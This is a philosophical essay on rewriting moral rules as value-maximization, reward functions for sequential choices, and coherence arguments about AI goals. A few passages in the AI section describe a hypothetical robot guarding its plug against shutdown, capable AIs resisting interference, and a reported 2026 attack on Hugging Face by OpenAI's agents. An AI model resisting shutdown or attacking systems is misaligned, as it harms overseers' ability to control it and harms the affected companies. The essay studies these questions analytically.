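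Further cases can rule out the color as her reason, since she would still choose the coffee if the cups were swapped. But we can't use further cases to decide whether Ann rejects an act because it "breaks a promise" or because it "has an outcome that ranks below keeping the promise." We built the ranking so that the two go together in every possible case. To decide which is her reason, we have to return to the dispute about explanation.

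Schwarz also points out that many everyday reasons aren't properties of finely described outcomes. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but the outcome with the umbrella is better because you stay dry. The rain, a fact about the world, connects the act with something you care about. On the ranking version, "I told my brother I would come" might play the same role for Ann, by showing which act leads to an outcome without a broken promise. On the duty version, it could be the basic reason. How finely we describe her options therefore affects which of these reasons appears in the model.

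### Turning the translation around

Hurley proposes that every plausible consequentialist theory can be translated into an equivalent deontological one. He is replying to defenders of consequentialism, who sometimes suggest that it can restate rival theories in its own terms but not the reverse. To "deontologize" a consequentialist theory, we treat whatever makes outcomes better or worse as a reason for or against acts. The agent must then do the best act, meaning the one that good reasons decisively support.

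Egoism, for example, becomes the view that each person ought to do what she has most reason to do, and that her only reasons concern what is good for her. Similarly, we can describe a version of Ann who maximizes benefits and doesn't care about promises as following a duty to do the best-supported act, where only the size of the benefit supports an act, and her choices stay the same. The Stanford entry generalizes the point. A theory on which right acts maximize happiness becomes a version of one on which right acts show respect for humanity if we add that an act shows respect exactly when it maximizes happiness.

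The fact that a theory can be consequentialized is no evidence for consequentialism. Hurley thinks it has seemed to be evidence because of two further ideas: that it is always permissible to do what is best, and that facts about value should explain what we ought to do. He accepts both but denies that "best" must describe outcomes. It can be best for Ann to keep her promise even if the outcome is worse. This use of "best" is familiar, and what is best in this sense varies from person to person because different people have different acts available. Hurley therefore doesn't need the notion of "better relative to Ann" that puzzled Mark Schroeder.

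Michael Smith has argued that only the amount of good done by fulfilling an obligation can explain how strict it is. On Hurley's approach, the strictness can come from the strength of the reasons for the act. The penalty of 5 in Ann's calculation could then measure how strong her reason is to keep her promise, and need not measure how bad the outcome of breaking it is.

Hurley's principle, "do what the best reasons support", excludes almost no moral theory. Hurley admits that it is thin but considers this an advantage, since both sides can accept it and then argue about what the reasons are. Consequentialists think that all reasons for acting are ultimately reasons to bring about good states of affairs. Their opponents think that people can also have reasons to respect, honor or keep faith with someone. This is a substantive disagreement about Ann's promise, and writing her rule in either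 form doesn't resolve it.

Andrew Schroeder observes that the argument counts against Portmore, who claims a special advantage for the consequentialist form, but not against Dreier, who can welcome it. If only verdicts matter, we should expect to be able to express the same verdicts in several notations.

### Where a difference could show

Two moral theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case agree about which acts are permissible. But nobody works out a theory for every possible case before using it. People extend their firm views about some cases to others, and the form they give the theory can affect how they do this.

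Suppose Ann could give up a benefit of 4 to stop Bert from breaking his promise. The duty version concerns only her own promises, so whether she should do this depends on her other beliefs. A ranking that covers all outcomes has to assign Bert's breach some value, even if that value is zero. If Ann's own breach counts as −15 and Bert's as −5, she should give up the benefit. If Bert's counts as −1, she shouldn't. Under either set of numbers, she shouldn't break one promise to stop Bert from breaking two, so we can't determine from her original verdicts which set to use.

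There is some evidence that the form of a rule affects what people do. Health economists often compare policies by adding up the years of healthy life they provide. The sum can also account for how those years are distributed, but Andrew Schroeder notes that it rarely does, even when economists agree that distribution matters. He cites Christopher Murray, who proposed adjusting a standard measure of health only where there was a consensus on the values involved. Murray reviewed much evidence that people care about distribution, but found it conflicting and left distribution out. Because the simplest sum was the default, disagreement about how to change it left it unchanged.

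The form also affects which acts people notice. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes may do something wrong that has a better result than any permissible alternative. Andrew Schroeder thinks such "better-but-wrong" acts may call for different reactions from the people affected, and may matter to how we think about punishment and forgiveness. In a single ranking, the doctor's act appears just below the worst permissible act, next to acts such as giving slightly too little to charity. If Ann breaks a promise and brings about an enormous benefit, her brother may have reason to feel both wronged and grateful. Recording the benefit and the breach separately makes this easier to see.

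Pragmatic consequentializers expect the translation to help most with risk. According to the Stanford entry, Lazar consequentializes his theory only so that he can extend its verdicts from cases with full information to cases without it. But those verdicts may not determine how to extend them. Suppose Ann can get 10 by breaking a promise or 6 by keeping it. If she knows that she promised, a penalty of either 20 or 50 for breaking the promise makes keeping it the better choice. If there is only a 0.1 chance that she promised, the act that brings 10 is worth 8 with the smaller penalty and 5 with the larger, so it is the better choice only with the smaller penalty. Choosing between the penalties requires knowing how serious the duty is, as well as what it forbids.

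Some deontologists would reject this framing. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act that has an equal chance of fulfilling an obligation and of being morally neutral. Andrew Schroeder answers that for a Kantian there may be no such act. If an act is judged by the principle on which the person acts, it either meets the obligation or doesn't, whatever happens afterward. On that view, Ann should ask whether it is acceptable to go ahead without checking whether she promised, and the answer need not vary in proportion to the probability that she did.

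Ann may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Say she has 0.9 confidence that only benefits matter and 0.1 that promises matter as well, and this time she knows she promised. If she averages the values the two theories assign, she gets the same totals, so she should break the promise if the penalty is 20 and keep it if the penalty is 50. This makes the large assumption that the two theories measure value in the same units. If she instead picks the act most likely to be permissible, she needs only the theories' verdicts, and she breaks the promise with either penalty.

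The dispute about notation affects Ann's calculation only if the duty version and the ranking version give a broken promise different weights. If they are different theories, she might divide her 0.1 equally between them. If the duty version's weight is 50 and the ranking version's is 20, breaking the promise is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.5, so she should break it, although she would have kept it if she had put the whole 0.1 on the duty version.

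## Sequences of choices: values for states and values for histories

Ann has mostly faced one decision at a time, but many rules concern how choices fit together over days or years. Whether we can write such a rule as maximizing a value depends on whether we assign value to each step, the final situation, or the whole series of choices.

### Rewards that add up

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical feedback, models a series of choices as steps in which the agent is in some state and chooses an act. The state and act together determine the probability of each possible next state. ("State" has a different meaning here. It is the situation at one moment, which the agent's earlier acts may have affected.) A policy gives an act for every state, and a history is the resulting sequence of states and acts. A reward function assigns a number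 to each act in each state. Rewards that depend only on the current state and act are called Markov rewards. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

Many researchers in the field accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. This is close to the forum commenter's claim about decision procedures, but it requires a stricter form of calculation.

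Suppose Ann visits her brother every Saturday and her sister every Sunday, and brings each of them either cake or flowers. The two compare presents, so she wants to bring them different things, but she doesn't mind who gets which. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for bringing her brother cake and flowers respectively, and s₁ and s₂ the corresponding rewards for her sister.

| Brother gets | Sister gets | Total reward | Acceptable? |
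|---|---|---|---|
| cake | flowers | b₁ + s₂ | yes |
| flowers | cake | b₂ + s₁ | yes |
| cake | cake | b₁ + s₁ | no |
| flowers | flowers | b₂ + s₂ | no |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to b₁ + b₂ + s₁ + s₂, and so do the totals of the other two. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat both of the others. If they tie for best with a total of M each, the other two also add up to 2M. Since neither of those exceeds M, both equal M. Bringing cake to everyone is then as good as bringing different presents.

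Discounting Sunday's rewards doesn't help. It multiplies s₁ and s₂ by the same number under every policy, because Sunday follows Saturday whatever Ann brings.

We can represent her aim directly by assigning values to whole histories. A weekend with different presents is worth 1 and any other weekend is worth 0. We can also keep the rewards and enlarge the states, so that "Sunday, after cake" and "Sunday, after flowers" are two states, with a reward of 1 for flowers in the first and for cake in the second. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest putting more of the past into the state when a goal depends on it. This is redescription again, applied to states instead of outcomes. It can require a very large number of states, since two acts at each step give more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps.

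### Which tasks have a reward function

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a designer who can convey a task to a learning agent only through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and the rankings may be incomplete. They prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express in some environments. Ann's presents follow the pattern of their main example, in which the agent must choose a different act in each of two states. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

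The answer also depends on how strictly the rewards must fit. Suppose Ann objects only to bringing flowers to both. If the other three policies must all have the same total, M, then flowers for both also totals M + M − M = M. But if they only have to beat flowers for both, a reward of 1 for cake and 0 for flowers is enough, because their totals are 2, 1 and 1, and flowers for both totals 0.

Some failures are less troubling. Suppose the only acceptable policy has Ann bring flowers to a cousin if they meet, but they never do. No reward function ranks this policy above one that differs only in having her bring cake, because neither policy ever collects the reward for that meeting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcome, so there can be no preference between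 them. Ann's four policies for her brother and sister produce four different weekends, so preferences among them are still possible.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding out whether a task has a reward function. The method treats the rewards as unknowns in a set of inequalities, which require, for example, that an acceptable policy have a higher total reward than a policy that differs from it in one act. If some rewards satisfy all the inequalities, the method returns them. Otherwise, the task has no reward function. They ran the method on 200 random sets of policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three acts. In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no reward function, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. So the failures aren't limited to contrived examples, although random sets of policies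 may not resemble the tasks people want done.

They also prove that a task can have a reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. This is the same difficulty as with Ann's penalty, where we could find a number for each problem but no single number that worked for all of them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a related result, an exact condition for when a set of policies, which may choose at random, can be the best ones under some reward function. Each state must have a list of good acts, and the set must contain exactly the policies that always choose from these lists. A reward of 0 for listed acts and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies best. Ann's aim fails the condition because whether cake is a good present for her sister depends on what her brother got. The condition also implies that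 no reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. If the random mixture is best, all three acts are on the list, so always playing rock is best too.

However, these limits concern sets and rankings of policies more than single policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any single policy that uses neither memory nor chance is optimal if the agent gets 1 for each act the policy prescribes and −1 for any other act. This works for the same reason as the indicator construction, and the rewards again just encode what the policy prescribes.

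### The axioms behind rewards

If Alice can rank gambles between histories, we can ask which rankings come from rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and treat finite histories as the outcomes. The axioms alone give each history a utility, which need not be related to the utilities of its parts. An agent with such preferences may need to remember its whole history to choose well.

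They then add one of three further conditions, each stronger than the one before.

| Condition | What it requires | Utility of a step t followed by a history h |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks possible futures | r(t) + m(t) × u(h) |
| Additivity | replacing one past with another doesn't affect preferences, even if the past and future are only part of a gamble | r(t) + u(h) |
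| Path-obliviousness | only the first and last states matter | value of the last state minus value of the first |

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the value of everything afterward. Ann's wish to bring different presents violates memorylessness, because her preference on Sunday depends on which present she brought on Saturday.

An illness that halves a person's enjoyment of everything that follows illustrates the difference between the first two conditions. She still ranks possible futures in the same order, so the illness is compatible with memorylessness. Suppose the illness itself is worth −1 and some future would be worth 10 to her in good health. One gamble gives her a half chance of the illness followed by that future, and otherwise nothing. Another gives her a half chance of the illness alone and a half chance of the future alone.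 Additivity requires her to be indifferent between them. But the first is worth ½ × (−1 + 5) = 2 and the second is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 10 = 4.5, so she prefers the second. A sum of rewards can represent this preference only if the state records that she has been ill, so that the later rewards can be smaller.

Path-obliviousness suits activities in which only the result counts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess and freestyle swimming, and contrast them with gymnastics and figure skating, where the way the athlete performs matters. Keeping a promise is more like the second kind of activity, because it matters how the result came about.

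### Best policies without rewards

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that an agent whose goal has no reward function can still have a best policy. They allow rewards to depend on the whole history, so they can handle the example of Ann's presents. When the number of steps is fixed, a ranking of gambles over histories can be expressed as a ranking by expected reward if and only if it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

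Their counterexample is an agent who treats a certain event as an unacceptable risk. She prefers any safe gamble, which has no chance of the event, to any risky gamble, which has some chance of it. She compares safe gambles by expected value, and risky ones only by how likely the event is. For example, she prefers a safe gamble with an expected value of 6 to one with an expected value of 3. But if we mix each with the same 1 percent chance of the event, she is indifferent between them, because both carry the same risk. This violates independence, so no reward function represents her ranking, even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

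She still has a best policy. Her ranking satisfies the weaker condition that replacing part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the whole gamble worse. So a planner can find her best act for every possible last step, then for the step before, and so on back to the start. Choosing at random doesn't do better, since a mixture of acts is never better than the best act in it.

Colaço Carr and colleagues care about this for practical reasons. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between responses, and existing guarantees for such methods assume that an underlying reward function generates the comparisons. That assumption is hard to verify, and it is false for a goal like the one in the counterexample. Once we had found the agent's best policy, we could still reward her for following it, but those rewards would not reproduce her ranking of the alternatives.

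### Do consistent choices imply a goal?

A dispute about advanced AI also centers on values for histories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such systems could be catastrophic, bases his argument on choices that others can exploit. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and will pay a cent to swap her slice for one she prefers. If she starts with mushrooms and pays for pineapple, then onions, then mushrooms again, she ends up with the same kind of slice and three cents less.

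Yudkowsky's post *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends a general version of this argument. An agent whose choices don't fit expected-utility maximization will in some situation do worse, by its own standards, than it could have. An AI much more capable than us would presumably notice any such weakness that we could, and remove it if that was worth the trouble. So we should expect it to look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people add that a powerful maximizer is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong.

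In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that every possible agent already looks like an expected-utility maximizer. He applies the indicator construction to histories, so that an act has a utility of 1 if the agent's policy prescribes it after everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. (If acts can affect how long the series lasts, the first departure must also reduce all later utilities to 0. Otherwise a robot might gain by holding still once in order to twitch ten more times.)

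Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the act whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a list of randomly generated acts. Each maximizes a utility function and nobody can exploit it, but none seems to have a goal. Such an agent might even understand the world very well without using that understanding when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but theorems about consistency don't imply this.

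His construction also removes the loss in the pizza case. A value on histories can be higher for "mushrooms after three trades" than for "mushrooms and no trades", and the customer has then paid three cents for something she wanted. Maurice's cycle disappeared in a similar way once staying home counted as two different outcomes.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments may make some behavior less likely without ruling it out. This is plausible for an agent that already has something like goals. A customer who notices that she is losing money is more likely to give up one of her three preferences than to start valuing circular trades. The twitching robot has no conflicting preferences to resolve, so it is under no pressure to change.

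In a comment on Grace's post, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Shah that "maximizes expected utility", understood as a description of behavior, is no use as an account of goal-directedness because it applies to any agent. He thinks we first need an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. Without one, the prediction that advanced AI systems will become coherent maximizers doesn't exclude any behavior, and a better argument for the prediction wouldn't fix this.

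### Is there a theorem about exploitable choices?

Shah grants that consistent agents maximize expected utility but denies that much follows from this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the premise itself. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) observes that papers and posts on AI safety often cite theorems which supposedly state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (in the sense used in Wald's theorem) unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley claims that no such theorems exist.

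The earlier theorems support him. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from axioms about preferences and doesn't mention dominated strategies. Wald's theorem does mention them, but it takes the payoffs as given and gives probabilities for one decision problem at a time.

An agent with incomplete preferences could avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. Ann doesn't rank helping her brother against helping her sister, even when helping her sister comes with a small extra benefit. Suppose she has arranged to help her sister with the benefit. Someone offers to let her help her brother instead, and she accepts, since she doesn't consider either option worse. The same person then offers to let her help her sister without the benefit. If she accepts again, she ends up with something worse than she started with.

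But she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She then refuses the second offer and keeps her arrangement with her brother. No series of offers can leave her with something worse than she could have kept. Her preferences remain incomplete, so no fixed utilities represent them. Her rule is about histories, because it requires her to remember what she has given up.

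One commenter on Thornley's post objected that he needs a more compelling case against completeness and that his title is wrong. Others use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent who avoids some kind of self-defeating choice is consistent in some way. Wald's theorem fits that definition, but fitting it isn't enough to show that every unexploitable agent maximizes expected utility.

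### What gives the claim content

To predict anything from the claim that an agent maximizes utility, we have to restrict its utility function. One restriction is to assign value only to future states of the world. These states can't include a record of how they came about, such as a log of the agent's acts, or Shah's construction works again. Under this restriction, going around the pizza cycle leaves a customer with the same slice and three cents less, so if she would rather keep the money, she isn't maximizing utility when she pays. The twitching robot still maximizes a utility function that gives every state the same value, so we must also assume that the robot isn't indifferent between all the states it could bring about.

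This restriction rules out too much to be a general account of what agents value. Ann's refusal to break promises concerns what she does, not just the state that results. If only the final state mattered to her, she would be equally content to break her promise and leave her brother with a false memory that she had kept it. Shah argues more generally that utilities over states can't capture everything we care about, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have such utilities.

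Another restriction is to require a simple utility function. Suppose an agent faces n situations with two acts available in each, which gives 2ⁿ policies. Fewer than one in a thousand of these policies have a description more than ten bits shorter than a list of the n choices. A short utility function with a fixed rule for ties can describe a policy this briefly, so requiring one excludes most randomly generated policies. Shah expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

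Simplicity doesn't exclude the twitching robot, though, because its utility function has a short description: each step is worth 1 as long as the robot has only ever twitched. A robot that maximized this would let someone unplug it, because protecting the plug would require doing something other than twitching. A robot that maximized its total number of twitches might guard the plug first. Both functions are simple and fit a robot that has only twitched so far, but only the second makes it sound dangerous. Safety therefore depends on which utility function describes the agent in situations it hasn't yet faced.

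By 2026, defenders of Yudkowsky's argument were relying on training to supply the missing restriction. They reasoned that developers reward AI systems for achieving results, and a system that runs in circles achieves less, so training should remove strange preferences about histories. One defender cites the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. The defender argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each step would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

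This argument is better than one from consistency alone, and Shah can accept much of it. He has said that the success of reinforcement learning makes him think powerful systems are more likely to be goal-directed, though not certain to be. But the argument now combines two claims, first that training makes AI systems care about outcomes, and second that a capable system that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. The pizza example bears at most on the second claim. The first is empirical, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence for it in one group of systems.

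The participants still disagree about how much of this the original argument contained. Some think Yudkowsky meant only that expected utility is the right model for an agent that already has goals, in which case Shah's construction doesn't address his argument. Others think his writings took it for granted that the agent would have goals. Shah's construction establishes the narrow claim in the title of a May 2026 post, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce systems that care mainly about outcomes.

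## Whether the rewritten calculation is still the same procedure

Shah's utility function fits everything the twitching robot does, but the robot doesn't use it to decide anything. The same can be true of people. Saying "She is maximizing expected value" may mean that the calculation describes her choices, that it is the right standard for judging them, or that she carries out its steps. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

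### A description, a standard and a set of steps

An example about probabilities, one of the inputs to the calculation, comes from Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. One patient in 200 has a certain cancer. A blood test is positive for 99.5 percent of the patients who have it and for 1 percent of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, a patient with a positive test has the cancer with probability

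(0.005 × 0.995) / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) = 0.33

In a study that Bowers and Davis cite, 95 of 100 doctors answered a problem of this kind with a figure close to the test's detection rate, which here would be 99.5 percent. By Bayes' rule, that answer is wrong. But we can get exactly 99.5 percent from the same rule if we suppose that a doctor thought, before the test, that two in three patients had the cancer. Her reasoning then appears correct, although she is still giving her patient the wrong number.

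A calculation can also describe someone's behavior, and be the right standard for it, without being the procedure she follows. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, point out that people have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and can recognize between 1,000 and 10,000 odors. Exact probabilistic inference over that many variables would take far too long, so nobody identifies a smell that way. A person who compares a new case with remembered ones, giving the most similar ones the most weight, can approximate the answer Bayes' rule gives without representing a probability. Griffiths and colleagues compare the mathematical solution to aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly but doesn't describe their muscles and bones.

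### Where the numbers come from

A calculation can replace a procedure only if the agent can find the utilities without first running the procedure. The indicator doesn't meet this condition because its utilities are the procedure's own outputs, so the agent can't know them until it has made the decision. If the procedure takes ten minutes, the rewritten version takes ten minutes plus the time for the arithmetic.

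The online post *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* argues that ordinary expected-value calculations have a similar problem. In its example, someone planning a birthday party can hold it indoors, outdoors or on a covered porch, and the weather may be rainy or sunny. That makes six outcomes, but only because she has already decided what counts as rain and ignored options such as sitting outside and leaving the cake indoors. She then has to decide whether the porch in the rain is better than indoors in the sun. The post questions how a hidden "true" utility function could help her unless it already contained that comparison. Estimating the chance of rain also takes judgment that she can't fully explain, and only the final arithmetic takes none.

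This seems right about where the difficulty lies, but the utilities needn't contain every comparison in advance. If Ann values benefits at face value and counts a broken promise as −5, the calculation can use those two judgments to rank any number of outcomes she has never considered, which her original procedure would otherwise have to compare case by case. The ranking doesn't depend on her verdict about the case at hand.

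### Counting the cost of thinking

Even when a calculation would give the better answer, working it out may not be worth the time, which suggests that expected value can justify shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy as the one with the highest expected utility of its result minus the expected value of the time and mental effort it uses. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 may stop at the second of seven gambles because all its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75. One of the other five might be better, but finding it takes effort.

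Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, give a formula for deciding whether to keep calculating. Their own application is a program that estimates how likely a theorem is to be true before it has finished the proof. For a further amount of computation r, the net expected value of computation is

NEVC(r) = Σ P(result | r) × u(result) − u(current result) − c(r)

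where the sum runs over the results that the computation might produce, u is the value of acting on a result, and c(r) is the cost of the computation, including the cost of delay. (Horvitz and Klein use an integral instead of a sum.) The agent should stop and act when no further amount has a positive net value. An earlier program, Protos, applied this rule to emergency medicine. It narrowed the range for a critical probability until the expected improvement no longer justified the delay.

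Suppose Ann can keep her promise, for a benefit of 6, or break it to try a plan that has a benefit of 20 if it works. She counts a broken promise as −5. She doesn't know the plan's chance of success, but she could find out by spending an afternoon on it. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance she would learn that the plan works with probability 0.8, which would make breaking the promise worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11. Otherwise she would learn that it works with probability 0.2, which would make breaking the promise worth 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1.

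Her rule of thumb, "keep promises", gives her 6 without any investigation. If she investigates, she breaks the promise only when that is worth 11, so she can expect

0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.5

which is 0.5 more than the rule gives. If the afternoon is worth 0.8 to her, the net value of investigating is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and she does better by following the rule.

But the rule justified this way still differs from the one that the Ann who never breaks promises follows. If the reward rises to 30, breaking the promise after good news would be worth 19. Investigating would then have an expected value of 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.3, an improvement of 1.3, which is worth the afternoon. The Ann who never breaks promises still wouldn't investigate, because saving time was never her reason for not investigating.

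### The cost of deciding how much to think

To find the figure of 0.5, Ann had to estimate how likely the investigation was to change her mind. Making that estimate also takes time. If the lost time is worth 0.1, she should make the estimate only if she expects it to improve her decision about whether to investigate by more than 0.1. Working out whether it will requires a third calculation, which also takes time. Eventually she has to act without calculating whether to calculate further.

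Horvitz and Klein deal with this practically by requiring the reasoning about when to stop to be quick or worked out in advance. Researchers usually keep it quick by looking only one step ahead, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose Ann's investigation consists of two phone calls, each of which subtracts 0.2 from her expected value. Neither call tells her anything on its own, but the information from both adds 0.5, so she should make both for a net gain of 0.1. If she looks only at the next call, however, she sees a loss of 0.2 and no benefit, and never starts.

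Lieder and Griffiths think that people mostly don't face the problem, because evolution, learning and development have already given them good strategies, which they simply carry out. People may also need a rule of thumb to choose between strategies, since making that choice optimally would be even harder than making the original decision optimally.

The regress therefore ends with a habit that Ann didn't choose by calculation. This is a serious problem for the claim that expected-value calculations could be her whole procedure, since she can't justify every step by an earlier calculation. It is less of a problem for expected value as a standard, because an observer can add up the habit's results over many decisions, including the time it takes, without Ann doing that calculation herself.

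### Can any behavior be made to look optimal?

If one button pays out 70 percent of the time and another pays out 30 percent of the time, always pressing the better one wins 70 percent of the time. People often press each button about as often as it pays, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. In a model described by Lieder and Griffiths, this can be a good use of time. The agent imagines the result of a choice before making it, and imagining takes time that she could spend on further choices. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining a result, she earns the most per minute by imagining one result and acting on it, which produces the observed pattern. With more at stake, she should imagine more results, and people do move toward always choosing the better option as the payments increase.

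Bowers and Davis had already objected to the wider family of models that explain behavior as optimal inference. Researchers can adjust the probabilities people start with, how strongly people think the evidence supports each hypothesis, and what they value, until the model fits. Bowers and Davis argue that if the data had been different, the researchers would have built a different model and still concluded that people are close to optimal. Resource-rational analysis also lets researchers adjust the mental resources people have and the penalty for using them. When the reward is 20, for example, researchers can make Ann's choice optimal by setting the penalty below 0.5 if she investigates her plan and above 0.5 if she doesn't.

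Griffiths and colleagues reply that they rarely aim to show that people are optimal. They use optimal solutions to form hypotheses about what problem people are solving. In their view, a particular model can fail a test, but a general framework, like the germ theory of disease, should be judged by whether it leads to successful new predictions. They think rival approaches in psychology have as many adjustable parts, but that those parts are harder to see. They add that researchers can sometimes measure people's starting probabilities separately. In one study of everyday predictions, researchers took the probabilities from data about the quantities people were predicting and derived the model's predictions from those.

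In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that another set of starting assumptions would probably fit the results just as well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the set the researchers chose. This objection is strong when the assumptions were chosen to fit the results, but weaker when someone has measured the probabilities independently.

Such measurements are harder to find for mental costs. Lieder and Griffiths say that assumed limits on the mind must be supported by evidence or tested, but they agree with two of their commentators, Ma and Woodford, that there is no principled way yet to choose those limits. They also suggest inferring the limits by assuming that people use their resources well. This can be useful, but the resulting fit can't then count as evidence that they do. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and agree with another commentator, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev,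 that successful models can show only that the assumption of optimality is useful, not that it is true.

When the experiment itself sets how much people lose by taking longer, their behavior can be suboptimal. In some perception experiments, participants work at their own pace to earn points, so spending longer on one judgment leaves less time for others. They gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most points per second. In another set of experiments, on planning, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their steps matched the best strategy about 55 percent of the time.

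### One model or several

Two people can both calculate expected values and still use different procedures, because they treat the answers differently. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research toward space colonization. A sequence thinker puts everything into a single model. She might halve her estimate for the vaccines twice, once for weak evidence and once for poor management, and reduce her estimate for space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent for various doubts. That leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05). Space research still has the higher expected value if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is possible if she is counting everyone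 who might ever live in space.

A cluster thinker makes the same calculation but treats it as one perspective among several, alongside expert opinion and the record of similar charities. She limits how much an uncertain perspective can affect her decision, so an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. Karnofsky thinks this leads to better decisions, because one bad estimate or missing step can make the result of a long chain of estimates badly wrong. He prefers sequence thinking for generating new ideas and for making assumptions open to criticism.

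Capping utilities wouldn't reproduce this limit. Karnofsky would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but wouldn't give $1 to a stranger who claimed the dollar would save N lives. The possible outcome is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how much he trusts the estimate.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, suggests how to include this in a formal model. Each perspective i gives an estimate eᵢ of an act's value, together with a spread uᵢ for how much the estimate might change if the perspective were improved. If the possible errors follow normal distributions and are uncorrelated, the standard way to combine the estimates is

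value = Σ (eᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ (1 / uᵢ²)

so an estimate with a larger spread has less influence. Suppose the record of similar charities suggests a value of 10 with a spread of 10, and a speculative calculation gives 1,000 with a spread of 1,000. The combined value is about 10.1.

The formula limits the effect of an extreme claim only if the spread grows with the claim. If the speculative estimate rises to 1,000,000 and its spread stays at 1,000, the combined value rises to 110, but if the spread also rises to 1,000,000, the combined value is almost exactly 10. A single model therefore has to include the other perspectives, an allowance for error in each, and a reason to trust more extreme estimates less.

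The agent also has to estimate that allowance. In his post on cluster thinking, Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who reasons that he should jump from a height. If the person corrects for being drunk by adjusting his estimates, he does so with the same impaired judgment and could just as easily choose too small a spread. A fixed limit on how much a strange argument can count would protect him even if he misjudged how reliable the argument was.

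Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) quotes a related proposal by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler for addressing the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler would assign probabilities to the options' true values in advance and treat each estimate as uncertain evidence about those values. GiveWell's later practice is simpler. It says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly handles the problem by skeptically adjusting the key inputs to its models, and that it plans to check more routinely how much its results depend on them. Adjusting inputs is closer to what the sequence thinker does, and doesn't by itself limit the influence of the whole calculation.

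Even a combined model that always reached the same decisions as a cluster thinker wouldn't necessarily describe her thinking. She can decide in favor of vaccines without settling how likely space colonization is or how good it would be, and her decision is consistent with many different answers to those questions.

### What a penalty of 5 predicts

An informative rewriting has to fit choices that we didn't use to find its numbers. Ann starts breaking a promise worth 6 when the reward for breaking it is 13.75 with probability 0.8. We inferred her penalty of 5 from that point, taking benefits and odds at face value.

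Another explanation fits the same choices. Ann may not mind breaking promises, but may treat a chance of 0.8 as if it were about 0.436. A reward of 13.75 is then worth 0.436 × 13.75 ≈ 6 to her, so she switches at the same point. The two explanations lead to different predictions about choices we haven't yet observed. In each row below, her other option is worth 6 for certain.

| New choice | Penalty of 5, odds at face value | No penalty, 0.8 treated as 0.436 |
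|---|---|---|
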